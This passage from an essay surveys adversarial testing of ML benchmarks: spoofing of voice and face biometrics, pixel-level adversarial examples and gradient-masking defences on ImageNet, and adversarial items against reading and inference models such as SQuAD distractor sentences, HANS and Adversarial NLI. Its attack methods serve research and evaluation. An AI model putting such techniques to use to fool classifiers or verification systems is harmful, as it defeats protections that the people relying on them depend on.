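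These weaknesses have shown up in systems that customers were using. In 2017 the BBC reported that a reporter's non-identical twin had got into the reporter's HSBC bank account by imitating his voice over the phone. The voice check accepted the twin on his eighth attempt, which let him see the balance and recent transactions but not withdraw money. Few thieves sound as much like their victim as a twin does, but he used no technology beyond a telephone. A test that scores each attempt separately is a poor measure of the risk from someone who can try eight times.

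### ASVspoof, from 2015 to the fifth edition

ASVspoof, a series of public challenges for software that detects fake speech, grew out of a 2013 conference session on spoofing. (ASV stands for automatic speaker verification.) The first challenge, in 2015, covered synthetic and converted speech. The 2017 edition covered replayed recordings, and the 2019 edition added fakes made with neural networks. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), the plan for the fourth edition, added a task for detecting fake audio in general, with no speaker recognition system to protect.

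For the latest edition, ASVspoof 5, the organisers replaced studio recordings of about 100 people with home recordings of almost 2,000 volunteers reading audiobooks. They also let the attackers practise. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe the process:

1. One group of contributors built speech synthesisers, and the organisers used the output to train stand-in speaker recognisers and fake-speech detectors.
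2. A second group cloned voices, tried them on the stand-ins, and tuned their methods according to the results.
3. The second group then used the tuned methods to clone a fresh set of speakers for the challenge.

The evaluation contained 16 attack methods, none of which appeared in the training data. Seven of them added a filter designed to mislead the detector, the speaker recogniser or both. The attackers adapted only to stand-ins for those systems. Once the organisers had fixed the recordings, attackers could not respond to the detectors that teams entered, much as in the 1999 DARPA evaluation.

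One track tested detectors alone. Two existing detectors that had done well on earlier editions had equal error rates of 29% and 36% on the new data. The best entry trained only on the supplied data got 8.6%, and the best one allowed to use outside data got 2.6%. The top entries in the second group mostly used existing large speech models trained on huge collections of recordings.

The other track was for complete systems that had to accept the right speaker and reject everyone else. The organisers' formula counts deliberate attackers and ordinary strangers separately:

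$$\text{cost} = 1.58\,P_{\text{miss}} + 0.16\,P_{\text{stranger accepted}} + 0.84\,P_{\text{spoof accepted}}$$

The weights are set as if spoofs were about five times as common as ordinary impostors. The organisers' own speaker recogniser had an equal error rate of only 5% against ordinary impostors, but with no spoof detector its cost on this track was 0.687. The best entry had a cost of 0.076.

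Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, later analysed entries from 53 teams. For teams limited to the supplied training data, the hardest attack to detect came from MaryTTS, an old program that joins snippets of recorded speech, rather than from newer synthesisers. The ranking used the best threshold for each detector, which the organisers could find only because they knew which recordings were fake. At the threshold they had set in advance, the top-ranked detector from teams allowed to use outside data would have accepted every fake. A simple rescaling of its scores largely fixed this.

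The organisers then asked the leading teams in that group to run their detectors on other collections, and four agreed. Their error rates were 3% to 4% on a sample of the new data, 10% to 27% on samples from earlier editions, and 7% to 15% on internet clips of celebrities and politicians. Differences in recording conditions may explain some of the increase, but detectors that did well against the newest attacks still had error rates above 10% on data from 2015.

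### A standard for attack tests, and NIST's use of it

ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard from 2017, defines a common set of error rates for testing spoof detection. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) describes the main ones. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of attacks of one type that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine attempts that it flags as attacks. A third measure, for the recognition system, is the share of attacks that it matches to the victim.

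Calculating the first rate separately for each type of attack avoids the problem McHugh found with DARPA's mix of attacks. A detector that stops every photograph but no masks can't get a good average just because most of the test attacks use photographs.

NIST used these measures in its first test of face spoof detectors. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine ones. They used nine types of attack, all of which were publicly known, so developers could have prepared for them. NIST meant to keep its selection secret to discourage tuning, then named the types that several developers could detect well. These are the best results on still images for attacks that aimed to impersonate someone:

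| Type of attack | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine users are flagged | Genuine users flagged when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photograph or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 13% | 20% |

No single algorithm achieved all of these results, because the best one differed from row to row. Most algorithms did much worse than the best. The perfect score on silicone masks comes from only 207 images, too few to rule out a true miss rate of around 1%. When NIST cropped the pictures to remove the edge of the photograph and the attacker's hands, error rates rose for every algorithm, which suggests that the detectors had relied partly on those clues. The summed scores of four good detectors gave better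 results than the best single detector on every type of impersonation attack.

### Why this field tests attacks

Buyers of these systems can lose money or let the wrong person across a border. Ngan and colleagues say the spread of remote sign-up and login, where no attendant watches the camera, prompted the test. Biometric Update's *NIST plans new biometrics test for presentation attack detection systems* reported that NIST wanted to inform prospective users as well as developers. Certification gives vendors another reason to take part. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, has laboratories attack a biometric component before certifying it.

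The narrow threat model in face recognition probably made more of a difference than the stakes, since firms that bought intrusion detectors and the air force bases that DARPA wanted to protect also had a lot to lose. Someone attacking a face recognition system usually wants either to pass as a particular person or to avoid being recognised, and in the attacks NIST tested they have to do it in front of the camera. A tester can photograph a mask once and show the picture to 82 detectors. A network intruder, by contrast, can attack any program, and the attack may work on one machine and fail on the next. Spoof detection is also easy to separate from recognition, so researchers could turn it into an ordinary benchmark in which the system sorts samples into real and fake.

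Testing recognition and spoof detection separately has also left the main rankings largely unchanged. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* still reported NIST's face verification results by false non-match rate. Separate tests make sense because a buyer can see whether the recogniser or the spoof detector is at fault, and because a guarded gate needs less protection than a phone app. But if better recognisers are easier to fool with a photograph, a buyer who looks only at the recognition ranking may choose a less secure system. A single score can cover both recognition and spoof detection, as the ASVspoof formula does.

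### Attacks that the tests leave out

Spoof detectors do worse on types of attack missing from their training data, and attackers can easily invent new ones. Ibsen and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker wears a T-shirt printed with the victim's face and covers their own face so that the camera detects the printed one. Border authorities had already identified this as a possible attack. In earlier work with the same shirts, two recognition systems accepted about 99% of them when the attacker knew which photograph the system would use for comparison. The best of five existing spoof detection methods had an equal error rate of about 12.5%.

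Ibsen and colleagues then built a detector that checks where the face is in relation to the body, and it perfectly separated the shirts from genuine users in their data. An attacker who knew about this check could lift the shirt in front of their face. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest adding a conventional detector, but they did not test the attack.

ASVspoof 5 also has gaps, since it uses only English read aloud and dropped the earlier task in which an attacker plays a recording through a loudspeaker in a room. The RADAR Challenge's *Robust Audio Deepfake Recognition under Media Transformations*, a separate contest in 2026, tests fakes that have been compressed or mixed with background noise or music. Those changes make the test more realistic, but they are natural perturbations rather than attacks.

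NIST's face test left out injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds an image or video straight into the software. In 2021 Chinese media reported that two people had beaten the face check of a government tax service this way, using doctored videos and a modified phone, and had issued fake invoices worth about 500 million yuan. A detector that recognises the edge of a screen or the texture of a mask may miss such a video, because the attacker never held anything up to a camera. Academic contests have begun to cover these attacks, and the 6th Face Anti-Spoofing challenge in 2025 combined physical and digital attacks.

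## Image classification: ImageNet and adversarial examples

People who test face recognition have a reason to study impostors, who may try to get through border gates that use it. The ImageNet contest, the best-known benchmark in computer vision, had no comparable security purpose. It ran every year from 2010 to 2017, and programs had to name the main object in a photograph. Hardly anyone stood to gain from a wrong answer.

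### What the contest counted

ImageNet's organisers collected pictures through web searches and paid people to check that each one matched its label. The 2012 version, which researchers still use, has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training photographs. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) counts 147 dog categories among the 1,000.

A program gave five guesses for each test photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if none of the five was the right label. They allowed five because a photograph may show several objects, such as a desk, a lamp and a cup, while the dataset records only one label. In 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet had a top-5 error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2015 the winning rate was below 4%. Papers now usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the first guess is right. Both measures weight all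 mistakes equally, so mistaking one breed of spaniel for another counts as much as mistaking a dog for a truck.

In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues distinguish a task, such as classifying images, from a learning problem, which is one dataset with one metric. ImageNet is a learning problem, but researchers treated a better score on it as progress on the task. Papers describing several winning entries in the ImageNet competition became some of the most cited in any science. Researchers also built software around the dataset, which made it easier to use than any rival. Many first tried ideas on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, then tested the promising ones on ImageNet.

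### Changes too small to see

A year after AlexNet's win, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a wrong label of their choice. For a picture $x$, a network $f$ and a chosen label $l$, they searched for the change $r$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

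The last condition keeps each of the picture's $m$ pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). Finding the exact answer is hard, so the paper uses a search that gets close to it.

Szegedy and colleagues' method of altering photographs so that a network mislabels them worked on every picture they tried. They published a random selection of the altered photographs, which looked the same as the originals but were all labelled as ostriches by AlexNet. The average change was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They called such pictures adversarial examples.

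Random noise did far less damage than tailored changes. One small network classified every handwritten digit in its training set correctly, but got all of them wrong after tailored changes averaging 0.058. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. When noise had made the digits almost unreadable, a network in the same experiments still got about half of them right.

Some altered digits also fooled networks they had not been made for, including networks trained on different data. Digits altered to fool one simple classifier fooled a similar one 87% of the time, but for some other pairs the rate was only 2%. An attacker without access to the target can therefore develop altered images on a substitute, though they may not fool the target.

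### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a change $\eta$ to the picture, the total becomes

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

If the attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$, the attacker increases the total most by raising every value with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering every value with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. If there are $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, the total increases by $\epsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

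A typical ImageNet input is 224 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. If every weight has size $m$ and each number changes by one brightness step, the tailored changes move the weighted sum by about $590m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about $1.5m$. This is why a network can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail against an attacker.

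Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. They therefore tried the same trick on real networks. Training software can already calculate a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the error. The attack takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in that direction:

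$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the error measure used in training, $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the right label. This step made GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, label a panda as a gibbon after changes about as small as an image file can record. When $\epsilon$ was a quarter of the full brightness range, a simple classifier of handwritten digits got 99.9% of the altered images wrong, and a more complex network got 89.4% wrong. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits.

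Goodfellow and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a front that looks fine on the images people normally collect. They also tried training a network on altered images along with ordinary ones, a remedy now called adversarial training. This cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though they measured it with the same one-step attack they had used in training. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images instead barely helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%.

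### The worst-case score for a bounded change in pixels

To define the allowed changes in the worst-case score, most research on adversarial examples sets a limit $\epsilon$ on how far any pixel value can move, which gives

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the network's answer is right and 0 otherwise, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. The usual limit on this change is 8 brightness steps for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet, which researchers consider too small to alter what a picture shows.

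Each number in an ImageNet picture can change by up to 4 whole steps in either direction, so it can take up to 9 values. That allows as many as $9^{150{,}528}$ versions of a picture, too many for anyone to check. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that calculating the exact score is intractable even for networks with one layer. Testers instead run an attack and count the pictures the network still classifies correctly. As with the Go programs, this score can be too high but not too low. Other methods can prove that no allowed change to a given picture will fool the network, but they often give scores far below the true figure.

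A network's accuracy under attack depends heavily on the strength of the attack. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the one-step attack produced top-1 error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet, so the network still classified about a third of the images correctly. Against a stronger set of attacks, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, falls from 76.5% to zero.

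### Why the main ranking never got an attack column

The contest ran for four more years after Szegedy and colleagues' paper, and researchers kept ranking networks by ImageNet accuracy long after it ended. For good practical reasons, they did not add a score for accuracy under attack to that ranking.

Entrants in the ImageNet contest submitted labels for a fixed set of images, but not the programs that produced them. To attack a network, the organisers would have needed to run it and, ideally, calculate its gradients. They would also have needed to alter the images separately for each entry, because the most damaging changes differ between networks.

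A column for accuracy under attack would also have been useless for ranking the entries, because ordinary networks score at or near zero under a strong attack within the usual limits on changes to the image. A team could have raised its score through adversarial training, but that would have lowered the accuracy on ordinary images, which decided the contest. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no network had yet resisted these changes while matching the best accuracy on ordinary images.

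That sacrifice would have been hard to justify to people who wanted to sort holiday photographs. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), which tested for attacks and natural faults together, describes attacks as rare in practice and says they take a lot of computation. Natural faults such as blur are common and take less computation to test.

So researchers studied attacks separately, and ImageNet rankings didn't show how a network would perform under attack. Croce and colleagues count more than 3,000 papers on attacks, and researchers in the field built their own software libraries and held their own contests in 2017 and 2018. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) finds that papers on robust networks almost always report accuracy with and without an attack, but rarely report an ordinary network's accuracy on the same pictures. Without that figure, readers couldn't see how much accuracy was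 lost by making a network robust.

### Defences that hid the gradient

By early 2018, researchers were publishing new defences faster than others could check them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, all meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

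Some attacks follow the model's gradient to find changes to a picture that make the model misclassify it. A defence that disrupts the gradient stops such an attack, but pictures that fool the model still exist. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways defences disrupted the gradient. Some added a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. Others added randomness, so that the gradient changed each time. The rest passed the picture through so many rounds of calculation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large.

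An attacker can get around each trick, for example by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, or by averaging the gradient over many random runs. These defences did well in their designers' tests because the designers used standard attacks, which the defences happened to disable. One of the two defences that did not hide the gradient was a stronger form of adversarial training by Madry and others. It still works in part, and most of the networks that best resist attacks today use methods derived from it.

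Croce and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Tramèr and others of newer defences whose designers had tried attacks tailored to them. Many of these defences still failed against attacks that someone else had designed more carefully.

### RobustBench and its rules

In 2020 Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, a leaderboard for networks that resist small changes to an image. They wanted to test every entry the same way with a test that was hard to fool, and they achieved this partly by restricting which networks could enter. A network must have usable gradients, give the same answer each time it sees the same picture, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. These rules exclude the kinds of defence that Athalye and colleagues had found misleading. Croce and colleagues admit that the restrictions could bias the ranking against a sound but unusual defence, but they chose them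 to make the scores more reliable.

The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Three use gradients, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed network, and the leaderboard ranks entries by the lowest accuracy any attack has produced.

| Pictures | Network | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
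|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Madry and others, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Top of the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | Top of the RobustBench collection | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The table shows the RobustBench standings in April 2026. Its ImageNet rows come from the collection of networks that Croce and colleagues distribute with the benchmark. The ImageNet record is higher than the table suggests. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images.

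The extra attacks have changed the order. The second network on the CIFAR-10 list scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a tailored attack lowered its score to 73.10%. Another network's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Four published defences near the bottom score less than 2%, and one of them scores exactly zero.

The top ImageNet entry seems to be more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 even on unaltered pictures, but it is a much larger network. Bunzel compared 186 defended networks with ordinary ones. The 30 on ImageNet were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design, and 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, which gets 91.0%. Across all datasets, only two of the defended networks that Bunzel could match to an ordinary design were more accurate than their match, both by less than half a point.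 A company that never expects an attack would lose a lot of accuracy by using a defended network, with no benefit in return.

### New photographs, fog and blur

ImageNet scores also fall without an attack. Recht and others (2019) made a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Salaudeen and Hardt report that networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. The new pictures seem to have been slightly harder. The networks had not memorised the old test pictures, since networks that scored higher on the old set also scored higher on the new one.

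ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), tests natural perturbations by adding fog, blur, noise and similar damage to the test pictures. The score is an average over five levels of severity and all types of damage. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy drops from 76.7% to 39.5% on this test. The same network's accuracy falls to zero when an attacker chooses changes that people can't see.

Protection against adversarial attacks does not guarantee protection against ordinary image corruption. Croce and colleagues tested three attack-resistant networks on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The networks classified between 22% and 39% of the images correctly, while an ordinary network classified 74% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across the full range of corruptions, so fog is an exception, but one that could be dangerous in a self-driving car.

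### Hardt's case for rankings

Although scores fall this much on new photographs from the same sources, the ranking of the networks usually carries over. The networks that did better on the old ImageNet test also did better on ImageNetV2, and the ranking on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with the ranking on ImageNet. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, gives this as a reason to trust the benchmark in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt still accepts most of the standard complaints, including that benchmarks invite gaming and that accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to accuracy on another.

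Salaudeen and Hardt put this to a harder test with ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but made to be as different from it as possible. It has 1,000 categories that are not in ImageNet, each with 1,000 pictures. Software chose the pictures by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. Salaudeen and Hardt trained six well-known network designs on it from scratch, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt (2022). The best one got about 50% right, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but the six ranked in the same order on both datasets. Each design also improved on the earlier ones by roughly as much as it had on ImageNet.

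They argue that the ranking of networks matters more than their scores. If some of the labels in a copy of a benchmark are replaced with random ones, every network will score lower on that copy, but it still measures the same ability as the original and should rank the networks in the same order.

The six designs were milestones spread over a decade, with large gaps between them, so their order was easier to preserve than that of two neighbours on a leaderboard. The preserved order is still good evidence that ImageNet was a sound guide to which ideas worked. It also provides the best defence of leaving attacks out of the benchmark, because a separate attack test would add little for anyone choosing between networks if the best network on ordinary pictures were also the best under attack.

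### Clean rankings and rankings under attack

Tang and colleagues collected the data needed to check this. They trained 49 network designs on ImageNet, with the same training methods wherever possible, and ranked them on unaltered pictures, on natural damage and under attack. Some of their attacks allowed changes of only half a brightness step, which leaves room for ordinary networks to differ. These were the top five designs on three of the tests:

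| Rank | Unaltered pictures | ImageNet-C | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNeXt-101 | ResNeXt-101 | ViTAE-S |
| 2 | WideResNet-101 | WideResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 |
| 3 | RegNetX-6400M | ResNet-152 | DeiT-B |
| 4 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 |
| 5 | Swin-B | RepVGG-B3 | ViTAE-T |

Three of the five best designs on unaltered pictures are also among the five best on ImageNet-C, and the top two are the same. None of them is among the five best under AutoAttack, which are all vision transformers. These cut a picture into patches and compare the patches with one another. The five best on unaltered pictures are mostly convolutional networks, an older type that scans the picture with small filters.

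A top-five list is a crude way to compare rankings of 49 designs, and the differences under attack may not matter much in practice, since any of these networks would probably fail completely at the usual limits. The contrast is starker on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where the ordinary network ranks third out of 99 entries for accuracy on unaltered pictures and last under attack. Another entry gets 93.79% of unaltered pictures right, slightly more than the leader, but only 0.26% under attack.

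Among networks trained to resist attacks, accuracy on unaltered pictures and accuracy under attack are more closely related. The five most resistant networks all get more than 93% of unaltered pictures right, while many lower-ranked ones get 85% to 90%, probably because larger networks and more training data improve both scores. So Hardt's argument holds for new photographs and largely for bad weather, but it extends to attacks only if the designers of all the networks have prepared for them.

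### Who would bother to change pixels invisibly?

A classifier's weakness to adversarial examples matters only if someone would exploit it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and others (including Goodfellow, who had helped start the field) doubted that many people would. They examined the scenarios that papers used to justify the research and found that real attackers seldom need to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or choose another picture. An attacker can also look for ordinary pictures that the system already gets wrong.

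Physical attacks partly answer this objection. Eykholt and others (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier classified it as a different sign in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. This shows that attacks on image classifiers can still work when the distance and angle change. But the stickers were plainly visible, so the experiment also supports Gilmer's point that an attacker doesn't need invisible changes. The stickers would fall far outside the limits that RobustBench uses.

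In a few cases, the attacker needs the change to be small. Someone uploading a pirated song wants it to get past the copyright filter and still sound right, and an advertiser trying to get past an ad blocker wants people to see the same advertisement. Croce and colleagues cite research on both. They also argue that resistance to small changes is necessary, though not sufficient, for security. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a network that fails when only small changes are allowed will also fail when larger ones are. This is a good reason not to trust a network that scores zero, but a weaker reason to prefer one that scores 73% to one that scores 65%, since the lower-scoring network could do better against stickers.

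Pixel limits have lasted mainly because a computer can check them. In another 2018 paper, Brown and others proposed a contest without these limits. Attackers could submit any picture that clearly showed either a bird or a bicycle, and a defence would lose if it confidently mistook one for the other. This contest was much closer to what Gilmer and others wanted, but the organisers needed people to look at each submission and agree on what it showed.

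## Language understanding: SQuAD, adversarial test sets and Dynabench

The bird-or-bicycle contest needed people to judge each entry, because no program could reliably determine what a heavily altered picture still showed. Language tests have this problem even with tiny changes, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while changing one pixel by one step leaves a photograph looking the same. Language researchers still tried to build an adversary into their benchmarks by paying people to write items that the best current model would get wrong, and paying other people to check them.

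### Scores above the human line

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests whether a program can find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected more than 100,000 questions for it from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Every answer is a continuous run of words in the paragraph, so a program only has to pick where the answer starts and ends.

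One score is the share of answers that match exactly. The other, F1, gives credit for partial overlap:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the program's words that belong to the right answer, and recall is the share of the right answer's words that the program found. If the answer is "John Elway" and the program gives "quarterback John Elway", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The first serious program averaged an F1 of 51.0%, compared with 86.8% for people.

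In January 2018, two companies passed the human exact-match score of 82.304 on SQuAD. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reports scores of 82.44 for Alibaba and 82.650 for Microsoft. Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing said that machines could now answer questions such as "what causes rain" with high accuracy.

Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) concluded that computers were not. The people whose answers produced the human score earned six cents an answer and had a suggested time of 24 seconds. On one question about the Scottish Parliament, one person wrote "Edinburgh" and two wrote "Scottish Parliament building", and the disagreement lowered the human score. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg told Full Fact that the human test was meant to check the quality of the questions, not to measure how well people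 read.

GLUE, which Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced in *GLUE*, averages scores on nine language tasks. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, report that the best average rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by May 2019. They gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 examples per task, and the workers averaged 87.1. Programs soon beat that score. Bowman and Dahl (2021) recall in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that the organisers of SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, had to drop most of the tasks people submitted because BERT, a language model from Google, already did as well on them as a majority vote of crowdworkers.

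The human scores were also imprecise. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), the human figure for one task came from five workers' votes on 100 items, so chance alone could have moved it by several points.

### A sentence about the wrong quarterback

One SQuAD paragraph, about Super Bowl 50, mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. A strong 2017 program answered Elway when asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The program changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

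A person who reads the new sentence sees a different number, which isn't an age, and a different game. Jia and Liang produced such sentences in four steps:

1. Software changes the meaning of the question by swapping words for their opposites, and names and numbers for similar ones. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC and foreign distribution.
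2. It picks a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, here "Central Park".
3. It turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

The attack tries each surviving version on the program and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. The result is a worst-case score over a very small set of allowed changes, at most five per question. Jia and Liang also ran a milder test that adds one approved sentence at random, without first trying it on the program.

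| Average F1 | Original paragraph | One random added sentence | Worst of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen published programs | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

People's scores also fell by 13 points in the worst-of-five test, mostly because when five groups answer the same question, one of them will probably make a mistake even if nothing has been added. The middle column is the fairer comparison, and there people lost 3.4 points while the programs lost almost 29. When one of the four programs that Jia and Liang studied closely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

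The attack partly changed the programs' ranking. The program that ranked third on ordinary paragraphs fell to twelfth under attack, and the second worst rose to eighth, so Hardt's argument that rankings carry over from one test to another is only roughly true here.

Jia and Liang contrast these failures with those of image classifiers, which adversarial pictures can lead to change their answers when nothing that matters has changed. The reading programs were too stable instead, and treated a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC. Retraining one program on paragraphs with added sentences raised its score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4, but it scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang used different fake answers and put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph. The program had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and a few familiar fake answers.

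In another version, the attacker could add any ten words, grammatical or not, and test thousands of combinations against the program. This cut the average score of four programs from 75.7 to 6.7. But the added words were much more specific to the program they targeted. Words chosen to defeat one program lowered its score to 2.7, but another program still scored 48.8 on the same paragraphs.

### The shortcut in sentence pairs

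Another standard task is natural language inference, in which a program has to decide whether one sentence implies a second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). One of GLUE's nine tasks uses MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that programs were labelling MNLI sentence pairs correctly by comparing words. If every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, "entailment" is usually the correct label. A program that relies on this pattern will correctly label "The judge was paid by the actor" as entailing "The actor paid the judge", but it will wrongly label "The actor was paid by the judge" as entailing the same sentence.

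McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS around this shortcut and two narrower ones. One is to assume that a sentence implies any unbroken run of words inside it, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The other is to assume that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". For each of the three shortcuts, they generated 5,000 sentence pairs on which it works and 5,000 on which it fails.

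Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, got nearly every pair right when the shortcut worked. When it failed, they mostly scored below 10%, though guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored zero on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

Training on MNLI had encouraged the word-overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 contain "not" in the first sentence only, so a program could handle them with a second shortcut. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data made the failures less severe. Researchers still use HANS. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinarily trained BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs that defeat word overlap.

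### Adversarial NLI, round by round

McCoy and colleagues had to guess the shortcut before they could test for it. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead had crowdworkers guess what would fool the models, and repeated the process as the models improved.

A writer received a short passage and a target label, such as "definitely correct", and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model gave to every label and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the item, and a third broke any tie. Writers earned a bonus for each confirmed model error.

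In one news passage, a goose runs onto a rugby pitch and the crowd chants its name. The passage implies the writer's statement that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, but the model classified the statement as neutral.

After each round, the team trained a new model on everything the writers had produced, including the items that round's model had got right. The test set contained only items that round's model was confirmed to have got wrong, including some from writers whose work never appeared in the training data.

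| Round | Model the writers faced | Passages | Items collected | Confirmed errors | Average attempts per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | about 19,000 | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger model | Wikipedia | about 47,000 | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained with rounds 1 and 2 | News, fiction, speech, Wikipedia and others | about 103,000 | 8.6% | 6.4 |

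The models became harder to fool. The error rate rose slightly in round three because of the new kinds of passage, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell to 6.9%. The writers also changed their methods. Over a third of the errors in the first round involved numbers, often dates and ages. By the third round, writers relied less on numbers and more on wordplay, near-synonyms and knowledge from outside the passage.

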